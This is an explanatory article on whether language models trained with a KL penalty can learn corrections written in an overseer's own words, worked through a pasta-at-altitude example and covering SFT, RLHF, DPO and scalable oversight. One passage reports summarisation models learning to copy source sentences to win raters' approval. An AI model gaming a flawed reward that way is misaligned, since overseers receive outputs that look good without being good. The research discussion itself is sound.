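# Training language models on corrections written in the overseer's own words

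## Corrections, overseers and training that stays close to a reference model

Developers turn a language model, a program that continues text, into an assistant partly by training it on judgements of its answers. Most of those judgements are scores or choices between two answers, which carry little information. A correction carries more. Someone who can see what is wrong with an answer writes a better one or repairs the faulty part, and the developer trains the model on the result. The practice is older than today's chatbots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) mentions a dialogue system whose builders asked people what it should have said instead, then continued training it on their replies.

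Overseers, who may be people or other AI systems, write corrections in their own words, often using words the model would almost never produce. Much of the training based on deployment-style feedback penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of itself from before the training began. This penalty makes it harder for the model to learn from such corrections. Can it still learn from them, and if so, does it pick up the overseer's phrasing, the overseer's point, or neither?

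One small case will serve throughout. A user asks why pasta takes so long to cook in the mountains, and the model answers with one factual error:

> Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air there is colder. That is why pasta takes longer to cook at altitude.

The cause is air pressure, not cold. An overseer could make a minimal edit, which changes the faulty part and keeps the rest:

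Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure there is lower. That is why pasta takes longer to cook at altitude.

Or the overseer could ignore the model's sentences and answer afresh, in a full rewrite:

> The air is thinner up high and presses less on the water, so it boils well below 100 °C and your spaghetti takes longer to cook.

### How probable is a text?

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on everything before that position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these next-token probabilities, as RLHF Book's *Definitions* set out:

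p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1–2) × …

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. Suppose each of the 25 words in the pasta answer is one token, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The whole answer then has a probability of about 3 in 100 million, even though the model produced it. A tiny probability alone therefore doesn't show that a text is unlike what the model would write.

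Researchers use logarithms to keep such numbers manageable. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Natural logarithms are measured in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The model's answer has a log-probability of −17.3 nats.

The figures in this example are invented but plausible. In the minimal edit, 24 words keep their probability of 0.5, the new word "pressure" gets 0.05, and "lower", which is easy to guess after "pressure", gets 0.9. The total is −19.7 nats, which makes the edit about 11 times less probable than the original. The full rewrite also has 26 words, but the model gives each of them only 0.05, for a total of −77.9 nats. The two corrections have the same length and make the same point, yet their probabilities differ by a factor of roughly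 10²⁵, because a modest shortfall at every word multiplies across the whole text. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that single tokens seldom have zero probability, but sequences can have probabilities that are "astronomically small".

### Three ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a fixed target text, one token at a time. The model predicts each token from the target's preceding words, not from what it would have written itself. Training minimizes the loss, which is the target's negative log-probability, so in the example the loss starts at 19.7 for the minimal edit and 77.9 for the full rewrite. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the update as a push towards each token in proportion to how unlikely the model was to generate it. The plain SFT loss doesn't include a reference model, so a developer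 who wants one has to add it.

Reward-based training, or reinforcement learning (RL), starts from the model's own attempts. The model samples answers, a scoring system rates them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the scores come from a reward model, a second network that developers fit to human comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four continuations of a passage. With 5,000 such choices they trained a model to write in a requested style, and raters preferred its output to the untrained model's 86 per cent of the time. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model. The KL-regularized form of this training subtracts a penalty from the reward:

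reward − β × [ln p(answer, trained model) − ln p(answer, reference model)]

The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes distance from the reference model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually comes at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies to every token.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue the same penalised objective with a simple loss on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. For each answer, take its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. Call this difference the answer's gain. The loss is

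−ln σ(β × [gain of better answer − gain of worse answer])

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training widens the gap between the two gains, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. A correction fits this format neatly, with the overseer's text as the better answer and the model's original as the worse. In the standard recipe, though, both answers come from the reference model itself. Where they do not, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fitting a reference model to the preferred answers, to reduce the mismatch.

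On-policy text is sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy text comes from anywhere else. Researchers working on preference data use the terms more loosely, and often count text from a slightly earlier version of the same model as on-policy. Thinking Machines compares off-policy training to watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy RL is like playing your own games and being told only who won. The full rewrite of the pasta answer is off-policy from its first word. The minimal edit is strictly off-policy too, but all but two of its words are the model's own.

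### KL divergence, in both directions

The penalty in the reward formula, averaged over the answers that the trained model produces, is a KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome) × ln [P(outcome) / Q(outcome)]

It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. The weights come from the first distribution, so swapping P and Q changes the result.

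Sort every answer to the pasta question into two groups, those that blame the cold and those that cite pressure. Say the reference model cites pressure 10 per cent of the time and the trained model 50 per cent. Then KL(trained‖reference) is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. The other order gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. The two figures are close. They separate once the reference model seldom or never cites pressure:

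| Reference model cites pressure | KL(trained‖reference) | KL(reference‖trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.001% | 5.06 | 0.69 |

The trained model is the same in every row. As the reference model's probability falls towards zero, the middle column grows without limit, while the right-hand column levels off at ln 2, about 0.69.

The middle column shows reverse KL, the usual penalty in RL, which grows when the trained model produces text that the reference model would not. The right-hand column shows a forward KL, which grows when the trained model stops producing text that the reference model would. Developers can keep forward KL low by mixing text sampled from the original model into the training data, as Thinking Machines did when teaching a model the contents of the company's internal documents.

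*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the SFT loss equals a forward KL, KL(data‖model), plus a quantity the model cannot affect. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from a course on post-training, Lambert says that SFT forces the model to spread probability over everything in the data, whereas penalised RL lets it concentrate on a few high-reward answers. He also warns against confusing the direction of KL that describes a training method with the penalty that a developer may add to the reward.

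### Why penalise distance at all?

Developers keep training close to a reference model mainly because reward models are wrong in places. They fit a reward model to answers from a particular model, and it is reliable only for text of roughly that kind. Training that optimizes the score hard enough finds text that scores well and reads badly. Ziegler and colleagues took a KL penalty from earlier work on dialogue agents and used it to keep the model in the region where the reward model was valid. They also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, which the reward didn't measure because their raters judged style. For 24-token continuations, they adjusted the penalty's coefficient, β, to reach a total KL of 6 nats in one task and 10 in another. In a test with an automatic reward, they found that allowing a larger KL led to higher reward and less natural text.

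Rafailov and colleagues add that keeping a model close to the reference model preserves variety in its answers, since without this constraint it can collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Developers also hope the constraint will preserve skills the model already has, and a separate body of evidence on forgetting bears on this.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model does not correct a bad reward. Ziegler and colleagues used it when they trained models to summarise news articles, and the models still learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 98 per cent of the time on one dataset. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers suspected that the raters had been checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

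Some recent training uses a weak penalty or none. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that the best strength varies by domain and that mathematics can do better with little or no penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another large Chinese model, describes removing the penalty from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert lists the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as having no reference model. In TMax, a recipe for training command-line agents that Lambert co-wrote, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version sets β to zero. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in mathematical reasoning, where a larger β delayed collapse but lowered accuracy.

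*CARE-RFT* (2026) traces the drawback to reverse KL's lack of an upper limit, shown in the middle column of the table. The penalty can overwhelm the reward on any token to which the reference model gives a very low probability, and new ways of reasoning may need those tokens. The paper also credits the penalty with preserving factuality and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so dropping it can make both worse.

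According to Lambert, developers can drop the penalty for drifting from the reference model when the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer, because such a program is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. These recipes still restrain the model, but mostly from drifting away from the version that sampled the training text rather than from the reference model. When the reward is an overseer's view of an explanation, a summary or a piece of advice, there is no such program, so the original case for the penalty still applies. Standard DPO needs a reference model anyway, because its loss consists of comparisons with one.

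### Overseers who cannot check everything

In the pasta example the overseer knows the right answer, but researchers who study scalable oversight worry about cases where the overseer may not. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use the term for overseeing AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires, and they count labels, reward signals and critiques as forms of supervision. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) emphasizes tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Both describe supervising systems whose work the overseer cannot fully check unaided.

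The obvious remedy is to give the overseer help, often from another model. Bowman and colleagues tested a simple version of this by giving people hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable AI assistant to talk to. The pairs scored about 10 percentage points above the assistant alone and up to 36 points above the people alone. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per task and results from four participants on each.

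The experiment did not train the assistant. Bowman and colleagues wrote that developers could likely use the output of such a team to update the model, but they did not test that step. There is also little practice to learn from, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. The more help an overseer has, the less reason there is to expect the correction to sound like the model it corrects.

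### Wording and content

Suppose the developer trains the model on the full rewrite, then asks the pasta question again without showing it the correction. If the model answers, "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because air pressure falls with height," it has learned the overseer's point but none of the wording. It might instead pick up the wording and keep its error, as in "Cold air up top, so bubbles get going well shy of 100 °C." It could also reproduce the whole rewrite, or keep giving the cold as the cause in its old style.

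The second outcome is a real risk. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which models trained on a stronger model's answers learned its style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. The loss alone would not reveal this problem, because only a handful of words in the full rewrite are about the physics, and a model can cut its loss a good deal by learning to write "up top" and "shy of".

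Developers sometimes want a model to learn the wording too. The GLM-5 team includes expert human responses in one stage of training as anchors for style, on the grounds that models trained only on model output drift towards verbose, formulaic prose. When an overseer corrects an error, the wording usually doesn't matter, and the correction succeeds if the model cites pressure in any words. A stricter test would use a different question. A model that has learned why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain should also be able to explain why a pressure cooker is fast, even though neither correction mentions pressure cookers.

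## The argument that an improbable correction cannot be learned

By the figures in the pasta example, the full rewrite is about 10²⁶ times less probable than the model's own answer. Someone who doubts that training can close such a gap could argue as follows:

1. An overseer doesn't write the way the model does, so the reference model gives the overseer's correction a very low probability.
2. All KL-regularized fine-tuning has the same optimum, in which every text keeps its reference probability, scaled up or down according to its reward.
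3. Rewards have an upper limit, so the scaling has one too. The penalty therefore keeps a very improbable correction improbable, even when it earns the highest reward.
4. On-policy training can reward only the texts that the model draws, and the model will practically never draw the correction.
5. KL-regularized fine-tuning therefore cannot teach the model the correction.

For reward-based training, the mathematics behind this argument is short and correct. How much it proves depends on the strength of the penalty.

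### The optimum only reweights the reference model

For a prompt x, reward-based training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution π over answers y that maximizes

sum over y of π(y|x) × [r(x,y) − β ln (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Here r(x,y) is the reward and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives the answer. Since r equals β ln exp(r/β), the two terms in the square brackets combine into one logarithm:

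−β × sum over y of π(y|x) × ln [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β))]

The expression under the fraction is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), fixes that and gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is now β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). Training cannot change Z(x), which depends only on the reference model and the reward. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*, where the KL divergence is zero. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof.

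In this optimum every answer starts from its reference probability, and the reward multiplies it by a factor. Two answers with equal rewards keep exactly the odds they had before training. For two answers with different rewards, Z(x) cancels out:

ln(odds after training) = ln(odds before training) + (difference in reward) / β

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, derive the same optimum in a different way. They show that, at that optimum, the reward minus β times the log-ratio of trained to reference probability is the same for every text. Each extra unit of reward therefore raises a text's log-ratio by 1/β nats.

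The optimum also gives a text at most e^(H/β) times its reference probability, where H is the largest total reward a text can earn. Liu (2026) states this bound for text generation in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, crediting earlier work by Foster and colleagues. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the largest possible increase is a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That could make a text common if the model already produces it now and then, but it would only raise a text's probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁶.

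*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

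On this reading, a correction is a hypothesis with a very small prior, and the overseer's approval is the evidence for it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a strong penalty keeps the update small. Without the penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, however improbable that text was initially. The penalty is meant to prevent this collapse, but the collapse would suit an overseer who wants the model to learn an unusual text.

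### A case with two answers

Suppose the model can give only two answers to a prompt, its usual one and the overseer's correction. For illustration, suppose a minimal edit starts out e⁻²⁰ times as likely as the usual answer, and a full rewrite e⁻²⁴⁰ times as likely. If each new word were a tenth as probable as the word it replaced, the minimal edit would replace about nine words and the full rewrite about 104.

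| | Minimal edit | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of the correction under the reference model | e⁻²⁰ | e⁻²⁴⁰ |
| Reward advantage needed for equal odds, β = 0.1 | 2 | 24 |
| Odds at the optimum with an advantage of 1, β = 0.1 | e⁻¹⁰ | e⁻²³⁰ |
| The same with β = 0.01 | e⁸⁰ | e⁻¹⁴⁰ |
| The same with β = 0.001 | e⁹⁸⁰ | e⁷⁶⁰ |

At β = 0.1, an advantage of 1 adds 10 nats. This raises the probability of the minimal edit from one in 485 million to one in 22,000, but for practical purposes the probability of the full rewrite doesn't change. If rewards run from 0 to 1, neither correction can become as likely as the answer it should replace.

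This problem does not arise for smaller corrections. The edit to the pasta answer starts only 2.4 nats behind, so the same advantage of 1 puts it ahead by about 2,000 to 1. The pasta rewrite starts 60.6 nats behind and remains far behind with that advantage.

The lower rows of the table show that the result depends heavily on β. An advantage of 1 offsets the penalty on the full rewrite at β = 1/240, or about 0.004, and some recent training uses far weaker penalties. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) set β to 0.0001 to train a trillion-parameter model to reason. At that setting, an advantage of 1 would offset 10,000 nats. Their method rescales rewards within each group of answers, so the formula doesn't carry over exactly, but a penalty that weak would rule out very little that an overseer could write. In such cases, the argument that improbable corrections cannot be learned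 has to rest on sampling.

### Texts the model never draws

Training may not reach the optimum. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains one reason. With REINFORCE, the basic on-policy algorithm, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated update is zero if a batch contains no correct answer.

If each attempt produces a given text with probability s, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which is close to n × s when s is tiny. In the two-answer case, the minimal edit appears about once in 485 million attempts, while Tang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question. The full rewrite has a probability of roughly one in 10¹⁰⁴, so it will practically never appear.

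Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model gives every finite text some positive probability, but correct answers with very low probability are "effectively invisible under finite sampling". This holds whatever the penalty is, even with β set to zero.

The premise is strongest when only one exact text earns the reward. If the reward is graded, the model can move towards the overseer's explanation in steps, each probable enough to sample. For example, an answer that mentions thin air might score slightly better than one that gives the cold as the cause. Researchers have long disputed whether such gradual change can teach a model anything new.

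### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

The dispute concerns mathematics and code, where a program can check answers. It starts from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

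Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved, it had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's reasoning, did extend the range of problems the model could solve, and it is the method in the study closest to training on an overseer's text.

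Wu and colleagues gave models thousands of attempts at each of 3,404 questions, before and after a long course of reinforcement learning called ProRL. The second version of the trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model never had, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Much of the benefit came on questions the starting model could already solve if given enough attempts. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first version of the trained model answered 96 per cent correctly in one attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts.

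A smaller result from the same study bears more directly on corrections. Wu and colleagues took reasoning written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how probable it was under their own model before and after that model trained on its own attempts. On questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, that the model could not solve before or after training, the probability of a typical token of Claude's text fell from about 0.11 to 0.07. On questions that the model could solve only after training, the probability rose.

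Several groups have replied. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the debate, ProRL argues that the limit appears only in fields where the base model has already had a lot of practice, and that training can extend a model's reasoning in other fields. Others object that pass@k overstates the base model's ability because it counts right answers reached by bad reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) borrows the wording of Yue and colleagues' title to argue the opposite for training that follows a curriculum.

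Tang and colleagues think both sides describe real stages of the same process. In their trillion-parameter run, a first phase of "discovery" widened the range of problems the model could solve, and a longer phase of "sharpening" made it more reliable within that range. They attribute the start of reasoning to training that amplified tokens the model did sample, although they had very low probabilities in the base model.

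In the newest experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*) tested which tokens account for the gains from reinforcement learning. They had a base model with 4 billion parameters write solutions to 120 AIME problems. Wherever its top choice for the next token differed from that of the same model after reinforcement learning, they inserted the trained model's choice. These insertions, at about 4 per cent of positions, raised accuracy on a single attempt from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3 per cent.

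Making the base model's likely texts even likelier did not consistently improve its results on these problems. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered about a third of the trained model's improvement. The few borrowed tokens changed much of what followed and nearly doubled the length of solutions, although the base model still wrote 96 per cent of every answer.

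The experiment shows that a few choices can redirect a long answer, but it doesn't show how improbable those choices were under the base model. The trained model's token was not the base model's top choice at those positions, though it may often have been a close second.

None of these researchers trained a model on an overseer's corrections. They also counted a question as solved if any text reached the right final answer, so their results show how well a model can find answers but little about particular phrasings. Still, both sides accept that training cannot reward what the model never produces. They disagree about how much training can change a model step by step, by rewarding intermediate texts that it does produce. The evidence suggests that this works to some extent, better in some subjects than in others, and that the model often loses other solutions in the process.

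### Is the penalty the obstacle?

According to this argument, the model cannot learn an improbable correction because the KL penalty keeps the correction's probability low. If the penalty were the main obstacle, removing it should help a great deal, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their main comparison of training algorithms, and the base model still outperformed the trained models when both had many attempts, which shows that the limit exists without the penalty. When they added a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed but pass@128 fell sharply. That drop counts against the penalty.

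Tang and colleagues saw the opposite. In tests on a smaller model of 104 billion parameters, removing the penalty from the first stage of training caused the model's output to collapse in variety and the reward to crash. In the main run, they kept a weak penalty through that stage and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. They dropped the penalty in the second stage, where they expected it to restrict exploration.

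Developers can also limit the model's distance from the reference model by stopping training early, without using a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* observes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. Such a limit can rule out a correction. In the two-answer case, a model that gives the minimal edit half the time is 9.3 nats from the reference model, near the upper end of the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. A model that gives the full rewrite half the time is 119 nats away. The limit applies to the average over prompts, so a model could exceed it on one prompt, but it could not switch to the overseer's style on all of them.

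Huang and colleagues make the most detailed case against blaming the penalty. Their theory concerns coverage, which is how much probability a model gives to the answers that training should promote. They measure it by the average number of attempts needed to produce a best answer, so a smaller number means better coverage. They construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average, and follow REINFORCE using exact updates, which remove the randomness of sampling.

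The expected reward rises throughout training, but for a long stretch the probability of the best answer falls, until it is exponentially small. REINFORCE updates each answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so a common answer that is nearly the best can gain faster than a rarer one that is better, and make it rarer still. Once the best answer is that rare, training provides almost no signal to make it more likely again. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the highest reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

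Coverage becomes exponentially worse without a penalty for moving away from the original model. A penalty weak enough to let the model come close to the highest reward doesn't prevent this, because it pulls the model back strongly only after coverage has already worsened that much. A strong penalty would protect coverage, but it would also hold the model near its starting point, as in the two-answer case at β = 0.1.

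The theorem proves that bad cases exist in a simplified setting with a single prompt and a separate adjustable score for every answer. In this setting, a model can fail to learn a good answer that it initially produced one time in six, and neither the presence nor the absence of a fixed penalty explains the failure. Huang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in real training, though their theorem doesn't show how common it is.

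Their remedy keeps the penalty and moves the reference model. Every so often, the developer replaces it with the latest trained version, much as Tang and colleagues did. If each round reached its optimum exactly, the rewards would compound, and after t rounds the model would be

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) × exp(t × r(x,y)/β)

where π_base is the original model. In the two-answer case at β = 0.1, each round adds 10 nats. The minimal edit draws level after two rounds and the full rewrite after 24. A strong penalty therefore needn't be a permanent barrier, provided that the developer keeps moving the point from which it measures distance.

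However, reaching each of those optima takes samples. In Huang and colleagues' guarantees, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the coverage measure, while the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the measure. For the full rewrite, the measure is e²⁴⁰ and its logarithm is 240, so the number of rounds is manageable but the number of samples is not. Moving the reference model makes the penalty less restrictive but does not solve the sampling problem.

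A developer who already has the correction can put the overseer's text straight into the training data instead of waiting for the model to sample it. Cao and colleagues show that a reward-based update on text from another source can leave the optimum unchanged, if the update includes the KL penalty and subtracts a suitable baseline from the reward. Supplying the text therefore solves the sampling problem but not the one caused by the penalty. At β = 0.1, the optimum still gives the full rewrite odds of e⁻²³⁰. To teach the model that exact text by this route, the developer also needs a weak penalty or a moving reference model.

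Two premises remain to be tested. The first is that corrections are improbable in the sense the argument requires. Every figure here is the probability of one exact text, but a model could make the overseer's point in its own words. The second is that all KL-regularized training has the optimum derived above. Supervised fine-tuning is a reason to doubt this, because it minimizes a KL divergence in the other direction.

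## What it means for a correction to lie outside what the model would say

The claim that a model would never write a given correction could mean four things. The model may give some token of the correction a probability of exactly zero. The exact text may be improbable, although the model often makes the same point in other words. The model may rarely make the point in any words. Or the point may depend on information the model doesn't have. The argument that improbable corrections cannot be learned conflates these cases, but they need different remedies, and the second may need none.

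### Zero probability

The last step of a language model, the softmax, turns each token's score into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is always positive, so every token, and therefore every text, has a probability above zero.

Zeros come from the sampler. Many systems draw only from a shortlist of likely tokens. In top-p sampling with p = 0.9, the sampler keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9, then drops the rest. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, write the result as

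p̃(token) = p(token) / (total probability of the shortlist), or 0 if the token is not on the shortlist

Suppose that, after "because the air", the model gives "there" a probability of 0.5, "is" 0.3, "up" 0.1 and "pressure" 0.05. The first three tokens fill the shortlist, so this sampler will never pick "pressure" at that point. On-policy training with this sampler can therefore never reward the minimal edit. The developer can fix this by sampling from the full distribution.

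*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) justifies truncation by explaining that a model's final layer can express only a limited family of distributions, so it may give positive probability to tokens that would never occur in a given context in real text. A correction that an overseer wrote is evidence that its tokens can occur in that context.

### Improbable strings

A token's surprise is its negative log-probability, and entropy is the model's expected surprise at a given position. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) describes how, when a language model samples a long text, the average surprise per token comes close to the average entropy across its positions. Long texts are therefore improbable even when the model wrote them, as in the pasta answer.

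Yang, Li and Holtzman convert average entropy into a branching factor, the effective number of choices per token. They found that training a model to be an assistant typically cut this number by a factor of two to five, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Even if the branching factor were 1.2 throughout, a typical 200-token answer would have a probability of about one in 7 quadrillion.

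A fair test compares the correction with the model's own answers to the same prompt. The full rewrite of the pasta answer does badly on this test, which shows that the model wouldn't phrase the explanation that way. The test doesn't show how often the model would cite air pressure.

### Improbable content

The probability that a model makes a given point is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses this idea to measure a model's uncertainty about meaning, by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and adding up their probabilities.

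Suppose the overseer gives the same reward to every answer that cites pressure and a lower one to every other answer. The optimum of penalised training then multiplies all the pressure answers by the same factor, so they behave like one answer. Wu and colleagues derive the result for rewards of 0 and 1. For a reward advantage a, it is

share after training = c × e^(a/β) / (1 − c + c × e^(a/β))

where c is the share of the reference model's answers that have the corrected content. The two groups reach even odds when a = β × ln[(1 − c)/c]. If c is 0.001 and β is 0.1, that is 0.1 × ln 999, or about 0.69. An advantage of 1 would raise the share to 96 per cent.

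| Share of reference answers with the content | Advantage needed for even odds, β = 0.1 | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.22 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 1.38 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.07 | 3 billion |

The exact text of the full pasta rewrite starts with a log probability 60.6 nats lower than that of the model's own answer, so it would need an advantage of about 6.1 to become equally likely. If rewards run from 0 to 1, content can reach even odds at this β if it initially appears in more than about one in 22,000 answers.

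The model learns to cite pressure, mostly in wordings it was already likely to use. Among the answers that cite pressure, the overseer's wording stays as rare as before. This is enough for an overseer who cares about the physics, provided that answers making the same point in other words are also rewarded. If only the overseer's exact text is rewarded, c shrinks to the probability of that one string.

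### Information the model doesn't have

Suppose the overseer knows that the user lives at 2,500 metres and writes, "Your water boils at about 92 °C." The question didn't mention the altitude, so the model could not have worked this out. The probability the model assigns to the answer is a poor guide here, because it might output 92 °C one time in ten as a guess. Training would turn that guess into a confident claim, which the model might repeat to users who live at other altitudes. Clinicians create the same problem when they edit a draft using facts about a patient that were missing from the prompt. A missing general fact causes less trouble, because it holds for every user and the model can safely memorise it.

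A fact the model rarely states can also easily look like one it lacks. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which label released a record, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 56 per cent of the questions, every answer was wrong. The researchers then added the true answer to the list and ranked the candidates with a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations. In 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier put the true answer first although the model had never produced it, so models encode some facts that they almost never state.

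### Scoring the pasta corrections

Token-by-token surprise shows where a correction departs from what the model would write. In the minimal edit, every word has a surprise of 0.7 nats except the two new ones:

> because 0.7 · the 0.7 · air 0.7 · pressure 3.0 · there 0.7 · is 0.7 · lower 0.1

Giving every word of the full rewrite a probability of 0.05 was a simplification. Here is a more realistic set of invented figures with the same total:

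> The 3.5 · air 3.0 · is 1.5 · thinner 4.5 · up 5.0 · high 3.0 · and 2.5 · presses 7.0 · less 3.5 · on 1.0 · the 1.0 · water 1.5 · so 1.5 · it 2.5 · boils 3.0 · well 6.5 · below 1.0 · 100 3.5 · °C 1.0 · and 3.0 · your 7.0 · spaghetti 7.5 · takes 2.0 · longer 0.5 · to 1.5 · cook 0.4

| | Model's own answer | Minimal edit | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total surprise (nats) | 17.3 | 19.7 | 77.9 |
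| Surprise per word (nats) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 3.00 |
| Perplexity | 2.0 | 2.1 | 20 |
| Words above 2 nats | 0 of 25 | 1 of 26 | 15 of 26 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, each token is as uncertain for the model as a fair coin toss.

In the rewrite, the words "thinner", "presses" and "less" express the physics and account for 15.0 of the 77.9 nats. The words "your spaghetti" add 14.5 and have nothing to do with why water boils sooner. Most of the total reflects style, so it is a poor measure of whether the model could make the point.

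The figures may be too favorable to the minimal edit, because an odd word can make the words after it harder to predict. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) added a single token to a fixed context and found that the more surprising the token was, the less certain the model became about the next one.

Totals and averages can lead to different conclusions about how far two models differ. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) scores agents on command-line tasks. The trained agent's individual actions are plausible under the base model, so the researchers also add up the log-ratios over the whole task to compare the two models.

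A few of the most surprising tokens can redirect a whole answer, as Zhang and colleagues showed by inserting a trained model's choices into a base model's solutions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured how improbable such choices are in other models trained by reinforcement learning. At positions where the trained and base models differed strongly, the base model gave a probability below 0.01 to only about 5 per cent of the trained model's top choices with one training method, and to almost none with another. By that standard, "pressure", at 0.05, is an ordinary change, while "presses" and "spaghetti", both below 0.001, are unusual.

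None of these scores fully captures whether a text resembles the model's own. *Thought Branches* (2025) inserted sentences into a model's reasoning and measured how much its later behaviour changed. Even inserted sentences chosen for their high token probability had less effect than sentences the model had sampled itself.

### How improbable is other people's text?

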